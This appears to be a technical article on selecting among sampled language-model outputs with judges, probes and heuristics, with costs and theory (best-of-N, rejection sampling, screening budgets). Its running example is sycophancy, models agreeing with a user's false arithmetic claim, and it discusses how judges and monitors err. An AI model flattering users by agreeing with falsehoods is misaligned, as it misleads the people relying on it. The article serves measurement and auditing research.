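# Choosing among sampled model outputs: model judges, cheap heuristics and their costs

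## Sampling many outputs and picking those that show a behaviour

Selection among sampled outputs means drawing many replies from a language model, often to the same prompt, and keeping those that best fit a purpose. Researchers use it to find out whether a model ever misbehaves in a given way, to collect examples for study or training, and to get one good answer out of many mediocre ones. The rule for choosing replies is called the selector. It can be a judge, which is a second language model that classifies each reply as showing the behaviour or not, or a heuristic, which is a much cheaper test such as a word search. Judges are usually more accurate and nearly always more expensive, so the choice depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a heuristic and whether the savings justify that loss.

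### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model randomly picks one according to those probabilities. An early pick can change everything after it, since a reply that opens with "Yes" continues differently from one that opens with "Actually". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours more likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, a method called greedy decoding.

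Even greedy decoding gives varying outputs in practice. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main cause is varying server load. The load determines how many requests the hardware processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum.

A sample is one output drawn at random. A hit is a sample that really shows the behaviour under study (the target behaviour), and the hit rate is the share of samples that are hits. A single greedy output can be badly misleading about the hit rate. If a model gives in to a user in 20% of samples, it will most probably not give in under greedy decoding, so the measured hit rate would be 0%. For this reason, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, drew 20 samples per question at temperature 0.7.

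Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that even when 21 samples all agree, the model might still give a different answer up to 13% of the time. At that rate, the chance of all 21 agreeing is still about 5% (0.87^21 ≈ 0.05). Rare behaviours need far more samples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts from a small model, so that an outcome with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 500 times.

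### A running example: agreeing with a false claim

Suppose the target behaviour is agreement with a user's false claim, which is one form of sycophancy. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user writes that he believes 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model what it thinks 18 − 12 is. A reply of 5 is a hit, and a reply of 6 is not.

Agreement counts as sycophancy only if the user's claim is false and the model knows the answer. When the user is right, the same words are ordinary agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues check that the model knows the answer by asking a neutral version of the question, so that they don't count ignorance as sycophancy. A broader form of the behaviour remains easy to find. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant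 trend since 2024.

A hit rate depends on the prompt as much as on the model. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues changed a user's objection so that it named a specific answer, and the share of samples repeating that answer rose by 48.9 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 14.1 in Qwen3-4B. Huang and Zhang saw similar swings on moral questions, where no answer counts as false. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often than in a control without pushback. When the user voiced a hedged doubt, the increase was 4.7 points. A statement such as "Model X agrees with false claims 20% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the user put the claim.

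### Recall, precision and false positives

Selectors can pick outputs that lack the behaviour or miss outputs that show it, and precision and recall measure these two mistakes separately. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on models' long-term memories of their users, compared a sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 replies and reported precision of 83.33%, recall of 80.65% and accuracy of 78%. Those figures fit only one set of counts, in which people marked 31 replies as sycophantic, the judge marked 30, and 25 were marked by both.

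Recall is the share of all hits that the selector keeps, here 25 of 31. Precision is the share of kept samples that are hits, here 25 of 30. The false-positive rate is the share of non-hits that the selector keeps, here 5 of 19, or 26%.

Precision falls when hits are rarer, even if the selector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. If the same judge sorted 1,000 replies containing 20 hits, at unchanged rates it would keep about 16 of the hits and about 258 of the 980 other replies, so its precision would drop from 83% to 6%. The 6% is not a reliable forecast for this judge, because 19 non-hits are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely and the benchmark's replies may be harder to sort than everyday ones. But the same arithmetic applies to any selector, so a judge with high precision on a balanced test set can have low precision in a search for something uncommon.

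### What the selector has to be good at

One confirmed hit is enough to show that a model sometimes agrees with a false claim. A person can read the ten highest-ranked samples, so each false positive wastes only a few minutes, while a missed hit can lead to the wrong conclusion about the model. The selector therefore needs to put at least one true hit near the top. If each sample has probability h of being a hit, the chance that N samples contain at least one is 1 − (1 − h)^N, which is 87% for h = 2% and N = 100. In the other 13% of cases, there is no hit for the selector to find.

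Precision and variety matter more when collecting examples for study or training. False hits spoil the collection, and a selector that keeps only the most blatant cases would fill a data set with gushing agreement and miss the hesitant kind. The standard method is rejection sampling, which either draws samples until one passes a fixed threshold or keeps every sample that passes. If the check is exact, the kept samples are fair draws from the behaviour posterior, which is the model's distribution over outputs restricted to those that show the behaviour. Xun and colleagues note that the average number of samples needed per hit is one over the hit rate, so a hit rate of 2% means 50 samples per hit.

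The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the usual measure of how far a collection has drifted from that ideal. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average of ln(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P, measured in nats, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. Suppose half of a model's true hits state bluntly that the answer is 5, and the other half first work towards 6 and then back down. If a selector's collection holds the two kinds in a ratio of 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 nats with the true mix as P and 0.37 nats with the collection as P.

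Xun and colleagues report KL divergence in both directions. Forward KL (from the posterior to the sampler's hits) grows when a method misses kinds of hit, and reverse KL grows when it favours hits that the model would seldom produce. The direction matters most when a kind of hit is missing altogether. If the collection has no backing-down replies, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL is only 0.69.

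Measuring how often a model shows a behaviour puts stricter limits on which samples can be scored. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows common practice and defines the sycophancy rate as the fraction of scored replies that a judge model marks as sycophantic. This fraction estimates the model's rate only if the scored replies are all of the samples or a random subset of them. Selecting replies that seem likely to be sycophantic before scoring inflates the estimate.

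Best-of-N selects a single best answer by drawing N samples and keeping the one that the selector scores highest. Here the wanted reply says 6, and agreement should be avoided. Only the order of scores among samples for the same prompt matters, so no threshold is needed, and a selector's ability to tell hard prompts from easy ones doesn't help.

Best-of-N also shifts the output distribution less than one might expect. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the KL divergence from the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier work had treated as the exact value. For N = 20 the bound is 2.05 nats. By comparison, restricting a model to outputs that show a behaviour found in 2% of its samples shifts it by ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A small shift does not guarantee a good choice, and it is disputed whether maximising a judge's verdict is safe.

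### The selectors, from cheap to dear

Choosing replies at random takes almost no compute because nothing has to read them. If 2% of all the replies say 5, about 2% of the chosen ones will too. Random choice therefore doesn't help find sycophancy, but it is a very useful control.

A word match checks whether a reply contains a given string. It works very well when the model must answer with a letter or a number. Gupta and colleagues graded their multiple-choice items by exact string match and used a judge only for free text, where word matches are much less reliable. A search for "you're right" catches "You're right to subtract, but the answer is 6", which corrects the user, and misses "5, as you say", which agrees. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar problem with the listed answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation", which models also write as "the FBI" or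 "F.B.I.". A badly chosen word can also be almost useless as a predictor. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used the presence of the word "user" to predict sycophancy in reasoning models and was correct 50–56% of the time, close to chance.

Checking a reply's length takes even less computation than matching words. Huang and Zhang observed one model that reworks the problem under pressure and corrects itself, and another that abandons correct answers without any written work, so a short reply from the second model might well be a warning sign. But the objection in SycEval, a widely used sycophancy benchmark, asks for a concise response, so good replies are short too.

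The next step up uses numbers that the sampled model has already computed, such as the log-probability of a chosen phrase, which can show how likely the model is to write "5" rather than "6". *Sycophantic Anchors* uses such a ratio, between the correct answer and the user's wrong one, to measure how strongly a model leans towards the user. The figure is the same for every sample if it is measured at the end of the prompt, so it can pick out risky prompts but cannot rank the replies to one of them. It does vary between samples when measured inside the reply, though it misses agreement expressed in words other than the chosen phrase.

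A model's own confidence is a related signal. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) scores each answer using the model's probability distribution at each token, without a second model, and reports better reasoning accuracy than greedy decoding. However, a confidence score doesn't show which behaviour an answer displays, and a model may be highly confident when it repeats the user's "5".

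Majority vote, also called self-consistency, uses only the samples' final answers and returns the most frequent one. If the model gives in to a user's wrong answer in 20% of samples and answers correctly in the rest, the vote returns the correct answer and discards every sycophantic sample, which makes it unsuitable for collecting examples of sycophancy. Keeping the minority answers instead works only if each reply has a final answer to count and the sycophantic replies remain in the minority.

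A small classifier is a small language model trained on labelled texts to give one verdict. Vennemeyer and colleagues use one, built on the older model RoBERTa, to detect praise of the user. In the running example, a reply can praise the user and still give the correct answer, 6, so a praise detector also flags replies that don't agree with anything false. Across many prompts, no classifier that sees only the reply can distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, because the two can have identical wording.

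A probe partly avoids that limit. It is a small, usually linear, predictor that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers as it generates text. Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions in the middle layers that separate sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a random hit scores higher than a random non-hit; 0.5 is guessing.) *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes the added computation at inference as negligible, since the model already produces the activations.

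Probes can need many labels. When Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, they needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the probe's best performance on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 240 on a 72-billion-parameter model. Probes can also transfer poorly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes with AUROC above 0.90 on either factual or opinion sycophancy, then tested each on the other kind. AUROC fell by at most 0.07 on Gemma-3-12B, but by as much as 0.30 on Llama-3.1-8B.

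A probe can still rank replies well after its threshold stops working. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found this when it applied a fixed probe to replies produced under other ways of influencing the model. Such a probe would remain usable for best-of-N, which needs only a ranking, but rejection sampling would require a new threshold and therefore new labels.

A judge that scores one sample reads the user's message, the reply and a written description of the behaviour. It can recognise agreement however it is worded and can check the claim against what it learned in training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority of human annotators on 81.5% of 300 replies. The annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time, so part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what counts as the behaviour.

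Model judges make mistakes on soft replies, such as "I can see how you get 5, and in a sense that works". *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two judges to assess replies from AI tutors and had people settle the 530 cases where the judges disagreed. People called 520 of them sycophantic. In a random sample of 100 cases where the judges agreed, people also overturned 10 "pass" verdicts. These errors are more worrying because checking only the disagreements would have missed them.

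The most expensive method is a judge that compares two samples and picks the one that shows the behaviour more strongly. The judge doesn't need to score samples on a consistent scale, but the sample it picks may not show the behaviour. For example, if two replies both say 6, the judge will pick the more flattering one even if neither shows the behaviour. The number of calls also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among 100 samples takes 4,950 calls, and even a knockout tournament takes 99, with the judge reading two samples in each call.

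### What selection costs

The total can be written as

total cost = N × cost of a sample + M × cost of a judge call,

where N is the number of samples drawn and M the number that the judge reads. One-off costs, such as labels for a probe, come on top.

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports how much computation sampling and judging take for competition mathematics. Sampling 32 answers to one problem from a model with 32 billion parameters took 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. A judge of the same size that reasons in writing before its verdict took another 3.1 × 10^16 to check all 32 answers once, about 60% of the combined total. Checking each answer twice would double the computation for judging. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters that outputs only a score took 4.1 × 10^14 operations, or 2% of the number used for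 sampling.

A rough calculation explains the gap. Reading or writing a token costs a model about two operations per parameter. If the sample has L tokens, the judge's instructions I tokens and its written reasoning R tokens, then

cost of a judge call / cost of a sample ≈ (judge's size / sampled model's size) × (1 + (I + R)/L).

A judge as large as the sampled model therefore uses at least as much compute to read a whole sample as the model used to write it, and writing reasoning as long as the sample doubles that amount. The small judge of Montgomery and colleagues uses much less because it is about a twentieth of the size, writes no reasoning, and reads answers from which the researchers have removed the solver's own reasoning. The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the computation that relates each token to all earlier ones and grows with the square of the length. It also understates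 the waiting time for reasoning judges, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another.

Long conversations add to the cost of a model judge when it scores them as they unfold. A judge that rereads a 12-turn conversation from the start after each turn reads 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 turns of text. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) lists judge cost as one of the limits on how many branches of a conversation an audit can explore, and uses probes to guide the search for that reason. Its audits produce 96 replies each, from models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. A ranking judge that takes the median of three calls per reply needs 288 calls to Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model than the ones under study.

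M can be smaller than N, though. In screening, a heuristic first discards most of the samples and the judge evaluates only the rest, so any hits the heuristic discards are missed.

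## Theory: how a selector's accuracy limits what it can find

The result of selection depends on how many hits the samples contain and how well the selector recognises them. A perfect selector never misjudges a sample, so no other selector can do better on the same samples.

### A perfect selector

A perfect selector returns a hit whenever the batch contains one, so with N samples and a hit rate of h, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − h)^N. At a hit rate of 1%, 100 samples give a 63% chance of success and 299 give 95%. At 0.01%, 100 samples give a 1% chance, 10,000 give 63%, and about 30,000 give 95%. As a rule of thumb, 3/h samples are enough for a 95% chance.

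The formula holds for one prompt at a time, so applying it to a hit rate averaged over prompts can mislead. Suppose half of a set of prompts have a hit rate of 2% and the other half never produce a hit. The average is 1%, but 100 samples from one randomly chosen prompt have only a 43% chance of containing a hit, and more samples from that prompt cannot raise the chance above 50%. If each of the 100 samples comes from a new randomly chosen prompt, the chance is 63%, as the formula predicts for a 1% hit rate.

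### A selector that is partly right

Many behaviours come in degrees. A reply can agree with a false claim outright or merely fail to contradict it, and a real selector's score tracks that strength imperfectly. The simplest model assumes that true strength and score both follow a normal distribution among the samples for one prompt, and that they are jointly normal with correlation r. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages,

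true strength = r × score + noise,

where the noise is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score does nothing to the noise on average. The chosen sample's expected true strength is therefore r × m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

There is an exact integral for m_N, given in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022):

m_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

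where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of a value below x. It gives about 1.42 for 8 draws and 2.51 for 100. For quick estimates, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)^4, which is correct to within about 0.01 in both cases.

The expected maximum of N standard normal draws grows slowly with N. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, list 2.25 for 50 draws, 3.04 for 500, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. They also advise against the textbook approximation √(2 ln N), which overstates the benefit of large batches. At N = 50, it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25.

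A weak selector can compensate by choosing from more samples, up to a point. A heuristic with r = 0.5 that picks from 100 samples reaches an expected strength of 0.5 × 2.51 ≈ 1.25, nearly the same as a judge with r = 0.9 that picks from 8, which reaches 0.9 × 1.42 ≈ 1.28. If a sample costs 1 and the heuristic costs nothing, the heuristic's total is 100 and the judge's is 8 × (1 + c), where c is the cost of a judge call. The judge is therefore cheaper when c is below 11.5. The reasoning judge that Montgomery and colleagues measured cost about 1.5 times as much as a sample, which would make the judge's total about 20.

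At higher targets, the heuristic needs many more samples for each one the judge needs. The heuristic reaches 1.93 when picking from 10,000 samples, while the judge reaches 2.03 with only 50. At those sample counts, the two methods would have the same total cost if a judge call cost 199 times as much as a sample.

Even when the heuristic's and the judge's picks are equally strong on average, the heuristic's picks vary more in strength because its noise is larger. In the first comparison, the heuristic's pick is weaker than an average sample about 8% of the time, and the judge's pick about 3%. Someone who needs a single convincing example would therefore prefer the judge.

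Under this model, perfect selection would gain m_N over a random pick and the real selector gains r × m_N, so the selector recovers a share r of the possible gain for any N. Here r is the correlation within prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) computed the recovered share and this correlation for five judges choosing among four replies. The two were within six percentage points of each other for every judge.

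Choosing among four replies is only a mild test of the model, though. The model assumes that the correlation holds equally well among the most extreme samples, which are the ones a large N selects. It also assumes that scores don't tie. If a judge gives its top mark to six of eight replies, the choice among those six is random.

### How far best-of-N moves the distribution

The KL divergence between best-of-N and the original model is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which can be derived from the ranks of the outputs. Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score lower. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank, while the rank of the highest-scoring of N samples has density N u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen samples, which is ln N + (N − 1) × (average of ln u). The average of ln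 u is −1/N, which gives the bound.

The result is 1.20 nats for N = 8 and 3.62 for N = 100. In a 2022 post on the mathematics of best-of-N, OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and concluded that best-of-N suits only small amounts of optimisation.

The calculation assumes that every output has its own rank. This assumption fails when a few outputs have much of the probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives an extreme case with only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As N grows, best-of-N returns the preferred output almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value keeps growing with N. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 nats when N = 100 and δ is one in a million. The formula is therefore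 nearly exact for long free-text replies but can be far too high for one-letter answers.

A small divergence also limits the benefit. A shift of D nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by at most √(2D) standard deviations. Best-of-100 produces a shift of 3.62 nats, which caps the gain at 2.69 standard deviations, and choosing by true strength achieves 2.51. No other method that stays equally close to the original model could do much better, so the losses in practice come almost entirely from r.

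### Estimating many values of N from one pool

The obvious way to find out how well best-of-N works is to run it many times and check each winner. OpenAI's post describes a much less wasteful method. Draw a pool of K samples, score them all with the selector, and obtain the true quality of each. Then consider every possible subset of N samples from the pool. The sample with rank k, counting from 1 for the worst score, wins in a share

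C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N)

of those subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It wins whenever the subset contains it and N − 1 samples ranked below it. The average true quality, weighted by these shares, estimates the quality of best-of-N, and the same pool serves for every N up to K.

If only the second-highest-scoring reply in a pool of four is a hit, the estimated hit rate for N = 1 is 25%, because each reply has weight 1/4. For N = 2 the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the estimate rises to 33%. It drops to 25% for N = 3 and to zero for N = 4, where the top-scoring reply is always chosen and is not a hit. Even a pool this small can show that choosing from more replies lowers the hit rate, though four replies are far too few for a reliable estimate.

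The estimates become noisy as N approaches K. In a pool of 100, the top-ranked sample alone carries 64% of the weight for best-of-64, and the top two carry 87%. An estimate for one prompt then depends mostly on the quality of two replies, so it needs either a much larger pool or an average over many prompts. The method also cannot estimate results for N above K.

### False positives set the ceiling

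The normal model suits graded behaviours but fits all-or-nothing ones badly. In the running example, a reply gives 5 or 6, and the user wants to know how often the chosen reply is a hit. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves the all-or-nothing case exactly for a fixed prompt. It shows that the result depends only on the hit rate and the selector's ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

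For rejection sampling, the figure that matters is precision:

precision = recall × h / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)).

The average number of samples drawn per kept sample is one divided by the denominator. At a hit rate of 1%, a threshold with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate gives 8% precision and needs about 9 samples. A stricter threshold with 50% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gives 34% precision and needs about 67 samples. Precision improves because it depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which rises from 9 to 50, while the lower recall only increases the number of samples needed.

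As the threshold tightens further, the ratio approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its lower left corner, where both rates are near zero. If s is that slope, precision approaches

s × h / (s × h + 1 − h),

and an even stricter threshold only costs more samples. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, precision can never rise beyond this limit. The limit doesn't apply to a selector that scores some of the hits above every non-hit, whose precision does reach 100%.

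Best-of-N has the same limit but approaches it differently. Let R(F) be the recall at false-positive rate F, and let ψ(F) = (1 − h)(1 − F) + h(1 − R(F)), which is the chance that a random sample scores below the corresponding threshold. Then

chance that the chosen sample is a hit = 1 − (1 − h) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The subtracted part is the chance that a non-hit wins: any of the N samples may be the winner, it is a non-hit with probability 1 − h, and the other N − 1 must all score below it. For a perfect selector the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − h)^N.

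At N = 2 and a hit rate of h, the improvement over a random pick is h(1 − h)(2 × AUROC − 1), so the selector affects the result only through its AUROC. For large N, AUROC determines very little about the result. Suppose selectors A and B both have 50% recall at a false-positive rate of 1% and 90% recall at 10%. They differ only at the strictest thresholds, where at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, A keeps 5% of the hits and B keeps 40%. With straight lines between these points on the ROC curve, both have an AUROC of 0.92. The table gives the chance that best-of-N returns a hit with each selector when the hit rate is 1%.

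| N | Selector A | Selector B | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 27% | 36% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 80% | over 99.9% |

A and B would be hard to distinguish in a trial with ten samples per prompt. At 1,000 samples, B is more than twice as good, and A has already reached its ceiling of 34%. The result depends on how the selector ranks ordinary samples when the batch is small, but on what it ranks at the very top when the batch is large. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that if best-of-N with some selector levels off below 100%, then other selectors exist whose results are almost the same up to any chosen N but end at 0% or at 100%. Their experiments showed a similar pattern on grade-school maths problems, where two Qwen3 models used as judges, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, gave the same accuracy at small N but diverged at larger N.

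The obvious remedy is to measure the ROC curve at very low false-positive rates, but this takes many labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, observing ten false positives requires labeling about 10,000 non-hits. One can infer almost nothing about this region from high AUROC values, such as those reported for probes.

For the same average number of samples, rejection sampling returns a hit more often than best-of-N. With the threshold set so that it draws 100 samples on average, it returns a hit 34% of the time with selector A and 45% with selector B, compared with 27% and 36% for best-of-100. Best-of-100 has to return something even when its batch contains no hit, whereas rejection sampling keeps drawing, and it stops early when a good sample comes first. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N whenever the ROC curve is concave. The advantage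 disappears as N grows. In practice, someone also has to choose the threshold in advance, the running time is unpredictable, and drawing samples one after another is slow.

### When more samples make the choice worse

For an all-or-nothing behaviour, a concave ROC curve also guarantees that increasing N never lowers the chance of a hit. The guarantee fails if a high band of scores contains a smaller share of hits than a lower band. For example, a selector might rank all hits above ordinary replies but give its highest scores to a rare kind of non-hit, such as a reply that quotes "18 − 12 = 5" at length to refute it. Suppose hits make up 1% of samples and these misleading replies make up 0.01%.

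Best-of-N then returns a hit if the batch contains at least one hit and no misleading reply. The chance of this is 63% at N = 100, peaks at almost 95% at about N = 460, and falls to 37% at N = 10,000 and 5% at N = 30,000. The chance of drawing a rare misleading reply follows the same formula as the chance of drawing a rare hit, so a large enough batch almost certainly includes a misleading reply. This is the simplest form of over-optimisation. How often it happens with real judges has to be measured, and the answer affects whether it is safe to pick the reply a judge scores highest.

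Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked what one can guarantee without knowing where the mistakes are. They assume that a learned score approximates a true quality, here taken to lie between 0 and 1, and that its mean squared error ε² is small over the original model's own samples. They then compare the true quality of the chosen output with that of a better distribution one would like to match, called the comparator. The difference is the regret. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N has a regret of at most

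C/N + √(N × ε²).

C, the coverage coefficient, is how many times more likely the comparator is than the original model to produce an output, averaged over the comparator's outputs. The first part shrinks as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain something as good as the comparator's outputs. The second part grows, because best-of-N can make any output up to N times more likely than it was under the original model, including one whose score is far too high. With ε² = 0.0001, the second part is 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 it is 1, which is the whole range of quality, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

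Huang and colleagues construct worst-case problems in which the regret of best-of-N does grow like √(N × ε²). They also show that even with the best choice of N, regret can shrink only like ε^(2/3) as ε falls, while the theoretical minimum for any method shrinks like ε. At ε = 0.01, these rates give 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

An exception covers searches for a yes-or-no behaviour. If the comparator makes no output more than a fixed number of times likelier than the sampled model does, best-of-N with a well-chosen N has regret within a logarithmic factor of the minimum for that fixed number. The behaviour posterior meets this condition because it makes every hit exactly 1/h times likelier and gives all other outputs probability zero. The regret is then of order √(ε²/h), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

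That expression also shows that a small mean squared error is reassuring only if it is far smaller than the hit rate, which is a demanding assumption for rare behaviours. A selector that scores every reply as zero is useless, yet at a hit rate of 1% its mean squared error is only 0.01. ε²/h is then 1, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing.

Huang and colleagues propose replacing best-of-N with inference-time pessimism. This method gives each sample a weight that is zero below a cutoff score and rises linearly above it, then accepts samples at random in proportion to their weights. A setting β limits the increase in any output's probability to a factor of roughly 1/β. If the limit is 100, the misleading replies in the example can make up at most about 1% of the choices, however large the batch. With the right β, the method attains the theoretical minimum, and further samples never weaken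 its guarantee. But the right β depends on the coverage and the score's error, which nobody knows in advance. The assumption about squared error also requires a score whose numerical value is meaningful.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a score's accuracy by squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not best-of-N's choice. Many scores are also trained only on comparisons between pairs of outputs, so there may be no true number to approximate. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the score and the truth disagree about which of two random samples is better, counting half a disagreement when only the score or only the truth has a tie. They also replace expected quality with the win rate, the chance that the chosen output beats a fresh sample from the original model.

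Under these assumptions, the regret of best-of-N is at most about N times the pairwise error, plus a term for good outputs missing because the batch is too small. If N is well chosen, no method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block therefore think the earlier case against best-of-N was overstated, and they note that tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the pessimistic method in practice.

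They accept that a large N is dangerous, since the first part of their bound grows with N. Their remedy, which is simpler than inference-time pessimism, is to draw N samples, take the top N/M by score, and pick one of those at random. M then limits how much more likely any output can become, and N can grow freely. In the example with misleading replies, choosing at random from the top 100 of 10,000 samples returns a hit about 95% of the time, compared with 37% for taking the top one. The method needs no new scores, but someone still has to choose M. Setting M to 100 works well here because 1% of samples are hits, but that rate would normally be unknown.

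The pairwise measure also has a weakness when a behaviour is all-or-nothing. Two non-hits are truly tied, so a score that ranks one above the other adds half a disagreement. At a hit rate of 1%, a selector that ranks every hit above every non-hit can have a pairwise error of 0.49, while a selector that gives every reply the same score has an error of 0.01. The bound is useful for such a behaviour only if the score has about as few distinct values as the true outcome.

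The choice between expected quality and win rate matters most for rare, severe behaviour. A reply that beats 99% of samples has a win rate of about 99%, so replacing it with one that beats 99.99% adds less than a percentage point, even if the new reply is far more alarming. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error gives no general bound on expected quality, and explain that the hard cases in the earlier work rely on improbable but very good outputs, which barely affect the win rate. Auditors often look for such outputs, with "good" meaning a strong example of the behaviour. Expected quality is therefore the more relevant measure for them, and the less favourable results of Huang and colleagues are the safer guide.

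## How to divide a budget between samples and judge calls

A search for a rare behaviour has to split its budget between samples and judge calls. The comparison by r × m_N was between using a heuristic and using a judge, but screening combines them, with the judge scoring only the samples that the heuristic flags. Whether this is better than judging every sample depends mainly on the price of a judge call and on the heuristic's recall and false-positive rate.

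### Judging everything or screening first

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 0.5% of its replies, so about 10 of 2,000 samples are hits. A sample costs 1 unit, a judge call costs 10, and the heuristic is free. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. Drawing and judging all 2,000 samples costs 2,000 + 20,000 = 22,000 units, or about 2,200 per hit.

A heuristic with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate keeps 8 of the 10 hits and about 100 of the 1,990 other samples. The judge then reads about 108 samples, so the total is about 3,075 units, or 384 per hit. Finding 10 hits this way would take 2,500 samples and about 3,840 units, which is less than a fifth of the total for judging everything.

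Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, give the general formula for a search that stops at its first confirmed hit:

cost per hit = (cost of a sample + cost of a judge call × share of samples that pass) / share of samples that pass and are hits.

The same average applies if the search continues after the first hit. Judging everything is the special case in which every sample passes. Setting the two costs equal gives the recall at which screening stops being worthwhile. If a judge call costs as much as c samples, the hit rate is h and the heuristic's false-positive rate is F, then screening is cheaper only if

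recall > (1 + c(1 − h)F) / (1 + c(1 − h)).

In the example, the break-even recall is just under 14%. Below that, the extra samples needed to replace the discarded hits cost more than the judge calls avoided. The break-even recall depends little on the hit rate, as long as the hit rate is small, but it depends heavily on the price of the judge, as the table shows for the same heuristic.

| Cost of a judge call, in samples | Cost per hit, judging everything | Cost per hit, screening first | Break-even recall |
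|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 204 | 250 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 500 | 270 | 43% |
| 10 | 2,200 | 384 | 14% |
| 100 | 20,200 | 1,594 | 6% |

The first two rows match the small scoring judge and the reasoning judge that Montgomery and colleagues measured on competition mathematics. With the small judge, screening needlessly discards correct samples, because the judge takes little enough compute to score every sample.

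Screening can't reduce the number of samples needed. Even a perfect heuristic would need 200 samples and one judge call per hit, or 210 units in the example, so no heuristic could cut the total by more than a factor of about 10.5. With the 80% heuristic, samples already account for 65% of the total. Further savings would have to come mostly from using fewer units per sample or raising the hit rate.

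If the samples already exist, for example in a log of past conversations, sampling adds no cost, and any heuristic whose recall exceeds its false-positive rate lowers the cost per hit. However, if a log contains 10 hits and the heuristic discards two, the log has no others to replace them.

### Where to set the heuristic's threshold

Many heuristics give a score, so someone has to decide how high a score earns a judge call. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the cheapest policy judges a sample exactly when its chance of being a hit exceeds a fixed value τ. If p is that chance for a given score, τ is the solution of

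cost of a judge call × average of max(p − τ, 0) = τ × cost of a sample,

and the lowest possible cost per hit is the cost of a judge call divided by τ.

Judging samples that each have a chance p of being a hit costs 10/p per hit found. In the example, discarding them and drawing new ones costs 384 per hit, so judging is worthwhile only if p is above 10/384, or 2.6%. Samples that pass the heuristic are hits 7.4% of the time and those that fail are hits 0.1% of the time, so the best use of this heuristic is to judge every sample that passes and none that fail.

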